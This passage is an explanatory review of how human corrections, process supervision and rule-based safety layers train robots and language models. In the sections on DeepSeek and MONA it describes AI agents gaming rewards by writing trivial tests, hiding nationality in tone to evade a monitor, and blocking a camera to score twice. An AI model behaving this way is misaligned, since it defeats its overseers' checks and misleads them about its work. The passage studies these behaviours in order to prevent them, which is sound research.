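Amin and colleagues use N = 50 when specialising the network. If the value is −600 now and −520 after 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 520 + 600 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of schedule. If it instead drops the shirt and the value falls to −700, the advantage is −150. The value function turns one judgement of the whole attempt into a score for each moment, whereas people can give feedback directly on a language model's reasoning steps.

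Amin and colleagues give actions with an advantage above a threshold the text label "Advantage: positive" and the rest "Advantage: negative". They usually set the threshold so that about 40 percent of the robot's own data counts as positive. The network trains on all of this data, with the label as an extra input, so it learns what both good and bad actions look like. In use, it always receives the positive label.

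Human corrections are always labelled positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always provide good corrections. The training data can also include the robot's own actions before and after a takeover. These get their labels from the value function, so the network can learn that the action that led to the takeover was poor.

### How much of the gain comes from people

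Amin and colleagues measured success rates and throughput, the number of successes per hour. Adding data from the robot's attempts more than doubled throughput on varied laundry and espresso and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates reached about 90 percent or higher on every main task except varied laundry, which they tested with button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

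The table shows how much of each kind of data went into these results. In the last task, which tested the removal of one specific fault, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up.

| Task | Attempts without takeovers | Attempts with takeovers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 per round | None | Throughput up 50% |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled |
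| Espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled |
| Box assembly | 600 per round | 360 per round | Throughput doubled |
| Collar facing up | About 1,000 | 658 | 97% success |

The T-shirt result shows that the robot can improve substantially from its own attempts, with people only judging the outcomes. For the tasks with larger gains, nobody trained a version without the corrections, so the share of those gains due to human takeovers is unknown. The T-shirt task is a poor basis for estimating that share because the robot already folded T-shirts well and mainly needed to get faster. Takeovers may matter more where the robot rarely succeeds, since it then has few good attempts of its own to learn from.

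The collar test could have helped settle this. The main text says that the robot learned "without any intervention data", but the appendix lists 280 and 378 correction episodes for the same test. Unless those episodes went unused, the 97 percent result is not evidence about learning without takeovers.

Amin and colleagues do not expect corrections to be enough on their own. Takeovers disrupt the task, vary in quality and can't easily improve subtle aspects of performance such as speed. Experts found the robot hard to correct once it folded T-shirts nearly as fast as they did. The researchers see takeovers mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find itself.

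How the network learns from its attempts also matters. Amin and colleagues applied two standard reinforcement learning methods to the same T-shirt data, and neither improved much on the network trained from demonstrations. One of them, advantage-weighted regression, gives poor actions little weight, whereas RECAP keeps them as labelled examples of what to avoid.

### Keeping the mistake next to its correction

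RECAP has to estimate which actions were mistakes, but an operator who has just stopped the robot often knows. Wang, Zhao and colleagues at the Chinese delivery company Meituan use this knowledge directly in *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026). When the robot is close to failing, the operator pauses it, moves it back to an earlier position and demonstrates a better continuation. This procedure, called Rollback, produces two recordings from the same starting point, one of the robot's mistake and one of the correction.

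Their training method, CFG-DAgger, labels the correction positive and the mistake negative, so it needs no value function. In use, the network predicts a movement under each label, a₊ and a₋, and the robot carries out

a = a₋ + 1.25(a₊ − a₋).

Suppose the robot is lining up a connector. If the negative prediction is to move 6 millimetres left and the positive one is to move 2 millimetres left, the robot moves 6 + 1.25 × (2 − 6) = 1 millimetre left. This overshoots the positive prediction slightly, in the direction away from the mistake.

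On the task of plugging in an Ethernet cable, CFG-DAgger did better than RECAP and HG-DAgger after every round of data collection. With all 200 demonstrations and 450 Rollback episodes, it succeeded in 70 percent of 30 trials, compared with 60 percent for RECAP. That difference of three trials could easily be due to chance.

The difference between the two methods is clearer in their progress scores, which were 0.90 for CFG-DAgger and 0.67 for RECAP. The scores give equal credit for grasping the cable, passing it between the arms and inserting it. They imply that all nine of CFG-DAgger's failures came at the insertion, while RECAP's 12 failed attempts completed half a stage on average. But RECAP was trained only on the Rollback data, without the hundreds of complete independent attempts that Physical Intelligence used. The comparison therefore favours direct labels when most of the data come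 from corrections, but is weaker evidence for a robot that can practise on its own.

*Meituan-Robotics-0* also shows that further corrections can stop helping on some tasks. When trained only on demonstrations, neither Meituan's network nor an earlier one from Physical Intelligence ever folded a garment within two minutes. Corrections improved both networks considerably on all three tasks. As corrections accumulated, however, Meituan's network levelled off at folding garments and placing lettered blocks but kept improving at inserting the cable.

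### What supervision costs

HG-DAgger depends on someone watching the robot constantly. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, define the burden on that person as

B = C × (L + I),

where C is the number of takeovers, L is the time lost in switching control and I is the average length of a takeover. Eight takeovers of 20 steps, with 5 steps lost each time, give a burden of 200. So do four takeovers of 45 steps. The formula leaves out the time spent watching between takeovers, which can be most of the work when a robot rarely fails.

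If a robot can ask for help, people may not have to watch it constantly. With ThriftyDAgger, the robot asks when a situation seems unfamiliar or risky. If several copies of its network produce conflicting actions, the situation is probably unfamiliar. A familiar situation can still be risky, as when a ring is jammed against the peg it should slide over, so the robot also asks when a separate network predicts a low chance of success. The user chooses roughly how often the robot may ask, and the program sets both thresholds for asking to match.

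Ten people each supervised three simulated robots threading rings onto pegs. With the methods that signal when a robot needs help, participants also played a memory game between signals. With HG-DAgger, they watched the robots throughout.

| Method | Rings threaded | Takeovers | Steps under human control | Pairs found in the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (person watches) | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 | – |
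| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 |

A robot that asks for help is useful only if it asks at the right moments. ThriftyDAgger's robots did best and interrupted people least. SafeDAgger, in which the robot asks for help when it predicts that the person would act differently, did worse than having a person watch constantly. A difference between the robot's action and the person's often doesn't matter, for instance when a gripper is moving through empty space.

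In a separate training test with one robot, ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts after training, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. But during training it used about twice as many steps of human control per successful episode, so some of its advantage may come from having more human data.

In *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a network predicts the force on the robot's hand as it inserts a plug. If the measured force differs from the prediction by more than a set amount, the robot stops and waits for a person to help. One person could therefore look after several robots. Force is less useful for detecting mistakes made before contact, such as moving towards the wrong socket.

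A takeover can also come too late. Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where people can't recognise danger and react quickly. Even if the person prevents an accident, the robot learns from a late takeover how to escape serious trouble, but not how to make the small adjustment that would have avoided it. Rollback deals with this by returning the robot to an earlier position, but it only works if the scene can also be restored. When it can't be, as when coffee has spilled, the Meituan team falls back on an ordinary takeover.

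Switching control can cause a sudden jump in both the robot's movement and the training data. If the operator's controls are in a different position from the robot's arms, the arms may jerk when the operator takes over. Wu and colleagues prevent this with motorised controls that follow the robot while it works, so the positions match when the person takes hold. Huang, Ma and colleagues instead smooth the recording by adjusting the last part of the robot's path so that it leads gradually into the correction. They also train a small additional network to add corrections to the original network's movements. They report that this raised average success by more than 37 percent over other methods. In simulation, a program generated the corrections, so those tests don't show how the method handles hesitant or inconsistent people.

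Operators who disagree with one another are a particular problem for RECAP. If one operator shakes a crumpled shirt flat and another smooths it on the table, a network can learn both techniques. But if one of the operators sometimes pulls the shirt off the table, RECAP still labels that correction positive, and the value function can't change the label.

### Fixing a behaviour without finding its cause

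A successful correction doesn't show why the robot went wrong. The collar test used a single orange T-shirt that always started in the same position. After training, the robot folded it correctly 97 percent of the time, but nobody had found out why it used to fold the collar face down. If it had been misreading the neckline, the fault could return with a differently shaped shirt. RECAP's value function can show when an attempt started to go wrong, because its prediction drops at that point, but not why.

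One remedy is to ask the person for the reason. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, have the operator take over and also describe the correction, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model uses the description and the recorded movements to write a small program:

cost = gate × (correction cost + λ × task cost).

The gate is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise. The correction cost measures how badly the robot is breaking the rule, and the task cost, weighted by λ, keeps the robot making progress. In the mug example, the gate might be 1 when the mug is within 20 centimetres of the plate, and the correction cost might be the mug's tilt in degrees.

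The program then sets a threshold from what happened just before the takeover. If the mug's tilt rose from 12 to 30 degrees in that time, the threshold is 12 degrees. When the tilt exceeds the threshold in a later attempt, the robot predicts where several possible movements would take the mug and chooses the one with the lowest penalty, without changing the original network.

Before accepting a rule, the system checks that the rule's score was higher before the takeover than during the correction, and that it crossed the threshold before the takeover. The second check is weak because the threshold is the lowest score from the same period, so almost any score that varies will pass.

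In a simulated coffee-machine task, the new method succeeded in 84 percent of 25 new scenes after eight corrections, while a version of HG-DAgger succeeded in only 28 percent. The paper is inconsistent about whether HG-DAgger received the same number of corrections, as in the main text, or three times as many, as in a figure caption. Even the larger number is very little data for retraining a large network. The new method also had the advantage of using the simulator's own physics to predict the result of each possible movement.

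The real-world tests are therefore more informative. With three to six corrections per task, robots completed an average of 61.0 percent of each task's stages, compared with 35.1 percent for the next-best method. The rules also carried over to new objects and rooms, though the improvement over the unmodified network was not statistically clear in one of the three test conditions.

An engineer can read such a rule and reject it if it misstates the operator's intention, which is impossible with a change spread across millions of weights. But the rule can only describe positions and shapes, not how hard the robot is gripping or how full a cup is. It also works only if the network proposes at least one good movement. Unlike a safety limit that engineers write in advance, it covers only mistakes that someone has already had to correct. It doesn't explain why the network made the mistake, and the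 unchanged network may keep proposing to tilt the mug, so the rule has to reject that movement every time.

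## Feedback on each reasoning step instead of the final answer

When an operator takes over from a robot, the correction applies to the moment the robot was going wrong. People can give a language model equally precise feedback because it can write out its reasoning in steps before it answers. Process supervision is feedback on each step, while outcome supervision is feedback on the final answer only.

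Suppose a bag holds 64 sweets, 16 of them red, and a model has to find the percentage that are red. It writes:

1. The fraction of red sweets is 16/64.
2. Cancelling the 6 on the top with the 6 on the bottom leaves 1/4.
3. One quarter is 25 percent.

The answer is right, but the second step is wrong. Cancelling digits happens to work here, but it would also turn 12/24 into 1/4. Outcome supervision compares 25 percent with the answer key and rewards the whole solution, so the model becomes more likely to cancel digits again. Process supervision approves the first step and rejects the second. If the model had simplified the fraction correctly and then written "one quarter is 20 percent", outcome supervision would have penalised two good steps along with the bad one.

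Outcome supervision takes less human work because a program can often check a final answer, while labelling steps requires someone who understands the problem. Researchers often use either kind of label to train a reward model, a second network that predicts whether a solution or a step is correct. They can then use the reward model to choose the best of several solutions or to supply the rewards in reinforcement learning.

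### Two comparisons on school mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. For process supervision, they trained a 70-billion-parameter language model to imitate human-written solutions. For outcome supervision, they showed the model five worked examples, let it write its own solutions, and trained it on the ones that reached the right answer.

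They also trained two reward models, one on whether each solution's final answer was right and the other on 9,856 step labels, which came from people marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. In the tests, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. The last column shows how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step.

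| Model learned from | Chose a solution by | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both kinds of supervision gave similar final answers, even though labelling a final answer takes at most four tokens and writing a human solution takes hundreds. The models that learned only from final answers made more mistakes in the steps leading to correct answers. The last column is noisy. The 19.8 percent would be 7.9 percent if a step counted as wrong only when both raters objected to it, and 31.7 percent if one objection were enough.

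The outcome reward model agreed with people's step labels 85 percent of the time but with its own training labels only 77 percent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a network than working out the answer itself. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when a system manipulates users into saying they are satisfied.

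*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), from OpenAI, repeated the comparison with harder problems, taken from the MATH dataset, and about 80 times as many step labels. People judged 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in most of them. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4 to predict the labels. The model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Three steps at 0.99, 0.3 and 0.95 give a score of 0.28, so a single doubtful step gives the whole solution a low score.

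The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the 500 test problems, choosing from 1,860 solutions to each. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from newer exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions to each, the process reward model got 72.9 percent right, the outcome reward model 63.8 percent and the majority vote 61.3 percent.

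These two reward models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment to isolate the effect of the labels. They used the large process reward model instead of humans to label solutions, then trained small reward models on the same solutions with different types of labels. The models trained on step labels did best at every amount of data. Those trained on labels that marked a solution as right only if all its steps were right did worse, and those trained on labels based on the final answer did worst. Part of the benefit of step labels therefore comes from rejecting solutions like the one about the sweets, and the rest comes from showing where the mistake is.

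### Why the two studies disagree about final answers

Lightman and colleagues think the main reason is the number of step labels. In their small experiment, a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better than outcome labels as the data grew. Step labels may also be more valuable on harder problems. If nearly every solution contains a mistake, a network learns little from being told that another one failed.

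The studies also trained different networks. Lightman and colleagues trained only the one that chooses between solutions, while most of the comparisons by Uesato and colleagues involve training the one that writes them. The closest match between the studies is in the last two rows of the table, where step labels cut wrong answers only from 14.8 to 14.1 percent. But that process reward model began as a copy of the outcome reward model and learned from a small set of labels, so it had little opportunity to become much better.

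### When step labels reduce the number of examples needed

Learning theorists have studied the same question in a simplified setting. Their results concern how many examples a system needs in training, whereas Mobileye's 2016 argument was about testing.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) considers a fixed rule that writes T tokens one at a time, the last of which is the answer. The learner knows what family the rule belongs to and has to predict its answers. With end-to-end labels, the learner sees only questions and final answers, while step labels also show it every token in between. A chain of 1,000 steps therefore gives it 1,000 examples of the same rule being applied.

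The benefit depends on how varied the family is. One measure is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs for which the family contains a rule for each possible pattern of yes-or-no outputs. For some families, the number of examples needed with end-to-end labels grows in proportion to d × T. With step labels, the 2025 bound grows only with d × log T.

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, then removed the dependence on T altogether. They show that the number of fully labelled chains needed is at most

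(c/ε)(log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where ε is the acceptable error rate, δ is the acceptable chance that training misses that target, and c depends only on the family. Making the reasoning ten times longer can therefore require ten times as many final answers, but it doesn't raise this limit on the number of labelled chains.

Step labels do not always help this much. Hanneke and colleagues also show that, depending on the family, the number of end-to-end examples needed can grow with T at almost any rate between constant and linear. When it barely grows, step labels can save few examples. Joshi and colleagues show that if the family contains N rules, a number of examples proportional to log N is enough with either kind of label. Any network stored on a computer belongs to a finite family, but for 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, log₂ N is 128 billion, so this guarantee has little practical use.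 Step labels can still make the computation easier. If a program can efficiently find a rule that fits single steps, it can also efficiently find one that fits whole labelled chains, but finding one from final answers alone may be intractable.

These results count chains, but a single chain of 1,000 steps may need 1,000 labels. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner can learn from far fewer labels if it chooses which steps to ask about. The algorithm breaks long problems into shorter ones, learns to solve those, and combines the solutions. The number of labels then grows more slowly than any fixed power of T. The proof covers only processes in which the next state depends on just the current state and the next input, such as keeping a running total on a clock face. Language models can use much more of their earlier output.

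A model that gets each of 100 independent stages right 90 percent of the time will complete the whole chain about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would almost never earn a reward based on the outcome. Rajaraman and colleagues make outcome feedback more useful by starting the model on short problems it can already solve and building up from there.

This theory assumes that each question has a single correct chain of steps and that a step label gives the correct next step, as in the human solutions that Uesato and colleagues used. In the OpenAI study, labelers only judged steps that a model had already written, and a real problem can have many good solutions. The theory therefore explains why step labels can reduce the number of examples needed, but it doesn't predict the size of the reduction for a particular language model.

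### Ought's argument for supervising process

Some safety researchers favour process supervision for reasons largely unrelated to reducing the number of examples needed. The research organisation Ought (2022) makes the case in *Supervise process, not outcomes*. One example is working out whether iron supplements would help a patient. A system could search for studies, keep the randomised trials with a low risk of bias, and summarise them. People would judge how well it did each step instead of whether the patient later felt better.

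Ought assumes that for many important tasks, such as making policy or forecasting decades ahead, nobody can observe the outcome in time to train on it. People can still supervise such tasks step by step, but only if they can divide them into short steps and tell which steps are good. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where a program can measure a finished layout's area and power consumption, but judging the individual design decisions takes detailed expert knowledge.

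The next premise is that outcome measures are imperfect substitutes for what people want. They can't fully distinguish good results from ones that only seem good, and a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the job. But an overseer's approval of a step is also an imperfect measure. The forum post *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* predicts that a system trained on approval will write increasingly elaborate explanations, which could become manipulation or even disinformation where the overseer can't check them.

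Ought also holds that a system is safe by construction if its parts have understood roles and each part is judged on how well it performs its role. The same forum post objects that people see the written step but not the computation behind it. For example, a system might compute for five hours and then propose sending one email. Ought wants to limit this hidden computation, but the post expresses doubt that a system limited in this way could do much useful work.

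The last premise is that whichever approach becomes established will be hard to displace. Ought concedes that end-to-end training has the stronger pull, because it improves results on the chosen measure even as the system's parts lose their meaning. Ought suggests that a process-based system could resist that pull by rejecting any change that would blur a part's role.

A commenter on Ought's post asked why the people maintaining such a system would build in that rule when they would be under pressure to improve results. The commenter thought modular systems were more likely to survive because they are cheaper. For example, the maker of a robot arm could combine a general vision network with a general movement network instead of training a system from scratch.

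Ought concludes that researchers should develop process-based methods before the most powerful systems are built. A year later, a result from Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI gave this some support, since the safer, process-based method also found more correct answers. They cautioned that nobody knew whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

### Why DeepSeek went back to final answers

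One of the best-known reasoning models then succeeded without step labels. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it trained a first version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question. A program rewarded correct final answers and the right format, but not the content of the reasoning. It then compared each solution's reward, r, with the rest of the group:

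A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Ignoring format, suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so right solutions get an A of 1.73 and wrong ones get −0.58. Training makes solutions with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, and taking a majority vote over its answers raised it to 86.7 percent. The model's solutions grew longer and it began to recheck its own work, although nobody had labelled individual reasoning steps.

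DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they judged steps or outcomes, because it had found that they encouraged reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. This could happen with the process reward model built by Lightman and colleagues, which accepted a solution that counted five ways for two people to exchange balls of the same colour, when there were ten. Reinforcement learning against such a model would reward the solver for making more mistakes of this kind. Retraining the reward model to catch them takes computing power and complicates training.

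*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives two more of DeepSeek's reasons: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Ought wants people to understand and endorse the steps, so it would see that limit as a safeguard.

DeepSeek trained the finished R1 with a mixture of feedback. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly reduced performance. For open-ended requests, DeepSeek used learned reward models. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the reasoning too. DeepSeek used these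 models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar rule of thumb. Outcome rewards are enough for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, but may not be for tasks such as creative writing. NVIDIA also combines feedback on reasoning and outcomes in its Alpamayo driving models, rewarding both the written reason and the trajectory.

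Researchers have made step labels cheaper by generating them automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common method, in which a program generates many continuations from a given step and scores the step by how many reach the right answer. These labels still measure outcomes. In the example about the sweets, the digit-cancelling step would get a high score because nearly every continuation from 1/4 would reach 25 percent. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), process reward models also typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models asked to criticise each step.

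### MONA: approving actions without rewarding their consequences

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies process supervision to agents, where a step is an action, such as writing a file, rather than a line of reasoning. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is meant to stop an agent from learning schemes that combine several actions, none sufficient alone, to earn an undeserved reward. An overseer may not be able to spot such a scheme from the actions.

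In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action that maximises

reward now + expected rewards from all later steps.

Under MONA, it favours the action that maximises

reward now + the overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action leads to, so consequences the overseer didn't expect can't raise the action's approval.

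Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests score 0.9 for correctness, and the program later scores 0.6 because it passes only some of them. Trivial tests also score 0.9, but the program passes them all and scores 1. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 1.5 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on that step's reward, which is 0.9 either way, so the agent gains nothing from making its later work easy. An overseer who also valued thoroughness could give the thorough tests a higher score.

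### What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, giving both training methods the same feedback. The ordinary agent learned to write tests that were correct but too simple. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

In another experiment, an agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and more sceptically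 for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's accuracy fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

The hidden signal resembles leakage in a concept bottleneck, since the text carried information it didn't state. The monitor doesn't seem to have caused it, because the agent still hid nationality in its tone when the researchers once reversed the penalty by accident. In general, though, optimising readable reasoning directly can make it less informative, because a system can learn to satisfy the reader without changing how it decides.

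The third experiment used a grid world in which an agent is supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a block going in, so an agent that obstructs the camera's view can score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the MONA agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but the researchers could still find a planning range that avoided the cheat.

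MONA stops working if the approval depends on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of a decision made by a frozen copy of a model. The agent learned to influence that model through tone, and the cheating returned. Automatic step labels based on how often continuations succeed are therefore unsuitable for MONA.

### What MONA leaves unsolved and what it costs

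MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, an agent could still write a program that just stores the expected answer to each test. It could also mislead the overseer who approves its actions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step as large as people can judge accurately, which leaves open what to do when even small steps are too hard to judge.

They also acknowledge that a model might pursue long-term schemes for reasons unrelated to this training. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* considers this a serious gap. If an agent's long-term aims help it win approval for its next action, training on approval will strengthen those aims.

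An agent trained with MONA also won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. The usual example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring.

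The experiments provide little evidence of how large this drawback would be in practice, because two of them have only two steps and all three reward a known form of cheating. According to the forum post, it is likely to be very large for advanced systems. Late in a long project, a sensible next action may depend on everything the agent has learned so far, so an overseer might have to redo much of the project to see why the action makes sense.

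## Rule-based limits on what a learned system may do

An overseer who can't judge whether an agent's next action is wise may still know which actions are unacceptable. People can write rules against those actions, and a program can enforce them on the network's output, which consists of speeds, forces or steering angles. Nobody has to understand the network or restrict what happens inside it.

### Filters and constraint layers

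Engineers can put a filter between a trained network and the motors. The filter passes on safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe ones. It works with any network, and engineers can change its rules without retraining. But the network never learned to work with the filter, so a correction that is safe now may put the robot in a position that the network handles badly. *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) warns that such corrections can be short-sighted, with unpredictable long-term effects.

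A constraint layer makes the same kind of correction as a separate filter, but it does so during training, as the network's last step. Gradients pass back through it, so the earlier layers can learn to produce good actions within the limit. In numerical experiments by Yang and colleagues, two designs of this kind performed better than a separate filter.

### Finding the nearest safe action

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) presents a safety layer for machines that learn by trial and error, such as robots or data-centre cooling systems. The layer is meant to prevent even the first violation of a limit, whereas penalties can teach a machine not to overheat only after it has overheated several times.

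People choose a quantity to limit, such as a temperature, and set its maximum, C. The layer predicts the quantity's next value as g·a + c, where c is the current value and a is the list of numbers that make up the action. The list g gives the effect of each of those numbers on the quantity, and a small network calculates it from the machine's current state. The layer then finds the action a* that is closest to the proposal a and satisfies

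g·a* + c ≤ C.

If the proposal is safe, a* equals a. If not, the nearest safe action lies exactly on the limit, and the shortest way there runs along g, so a* = a − λg for some positive number λ. Putting this into g·a* + c = C gives g·a − λ(g·g) + c = C. Solving for λ, and setting it to 0 when the proposal is already safe, gives

λ = max(0, (g·a + c − C)/(g·g)).

Suppose a gripper is at the centre of a tray and must not move more than 1.5 centimetres to the right. The network proposes a = (2, 1), meaning 2 centimetres right and 1 forward. Only the rightward movement counts towards the limit, so g = (1, 0), with c = 0 and C = 1.5. Then λ = (2 − 1.5)/1 = 0.5, and a* = (2, 1) − 0.5 × (1, 0) = (1.5, 1). The gripper stops at the limit and still moves forward as proposed.

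The formula is exact only if the proposal runs into at most one limit at a time. Dalal and colleagues tested it in four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without leaving a safe area. They first trained the prediction network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. During later training, the balls and spaceships with the safety layer broke no limits in ten runs per task. Without the layer, many attempts ended in a violation, and penalties for going near the edge did not prevent this. Among the spaceships, only those with the layer learned to reach their target.

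The count of zero violations excludes the random practice episodes, which could end in a violation. A company would need existing records of this kind, or another safeguard while it collected them. There is also no proof that the learned predictions are accurate. Dalal and colleagues allowed for inertia by making the layer act early, for example when the spaceship's distance from a wall fell to 5 percent of the corridor's width.

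### Why the network can go on proposing unsafe actions

Suppose the gripper's target is 1 centimetre to the right and 1 forward. The network proposes (2, 1), the layer changes this to (1.5, 1), and the gripper overshoots by half a centimetre. Training should reduce the network's first number. But the gripper would still have moved 1.5 centimetres to the right if that number had been 1.9 or 2.1, so a small change to it does not affect the loss.

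In general, while the limit is active, the effect of small changes in a on a* is given by the matrix

I − ggᵀ/(g·g),

where I is the matrix that leaves every list unchanged. Multiplying it by g gives g − g = 0, so no gradient passes along g. In the example the matrix is [[0, 0], [0, 1]], and training can adjust only the forward movement. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that training can remain stuck indefinitely in such a case. Training on other situations may still shift the proposal, because the same weights produce all of the network's actions, but this situation gives it no push towards safety.

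Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this problem action aliasing. It also arises when engineers run a filter during reinforcement learning without passing gradients through it. In the methods Markgraf and colleagues studied, a second network, the critic, estimates each action's value, and training follows the slope of those estimates. A perfectly accurate critic would give 1.9 and 2.1 the same value, leaving no slope to follow, so an inaccurate one may help. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more harm when gradients passed through the correction, so a constraint layer is not necessarily the better choice.

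One remedy is to penalise the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions. For the gripper, the penalty is (2 − 1.5)² = 0.25, and lowering the proposed 2 reduces it. But the penalty has less effect as the proposal nears 1.5, so the proposal may stall there instead of reaching 1. Markgraf and colleagues therefore train another critic to predict future penalties as well. In a simple navigation problem, this moved the proposal into the safe region, while the ordinary penalty left it at the edge. With such remedies, constraint layers matched or outperformed filters in a range of tasks.

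### Shields that look further ahead

A check that looks only one step ahead can come too late if the machine needs several steps to stop. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with a shield, a program that blocks any action after which a violation might become unavoidable.

"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" gives the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, while 0 to 1 litres flow out. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds, so opening it can add up to six litres before it can close again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

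To build a shield, engineers write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". They also supply a simplified model of everything the environment might do. An algorithm treats the environment as an opponent in a game and finds every situation from which the machine can always follow the rules. The shield permits only actions that keep the machine in those situations. It can give the network a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe choice.

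Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation, and blocks no more actions than necessary, if the model covers everything the real environment can do. If water could flow into the tank at 3 litres a second and the model didn't allow for it, opening the valve at 93 litres might add 9 litres and overflow the tank.

In experiments with shielding, a simulated car learned to drive around a block without ever crashing, while the unshielded version was still crashing at the end of training. Shielding usually sped up learning too, though in the submarine game *Seaquest* it prevented violations without changing the score.

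The shield has to stay on after training. If the learner receives the ordinary reward when the shield replaces an unsafe choice, training doesn't discourage that choice. Penalizing the choice can discourage it, but doesn't guarantee that the final network will avoid it.

### Optimisation inside the network: OptNet and BarrierNet

Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, built a more general layer whose output is the solution to an optimisation problem. The layer finds the list of numbers z that minimises

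½zᵀQz + qᵀz, subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h.

The safety layer solves a special case of this problem, with Q = I, q = −a and a single inequality. OptNet can take any of the quantities in the problem from earlier layers or learn them during training. The solution must satisfy a known set of equations, and differentiating them shows how the solution changes with those quantities. This gives the gradients for training with almost no extra computation.

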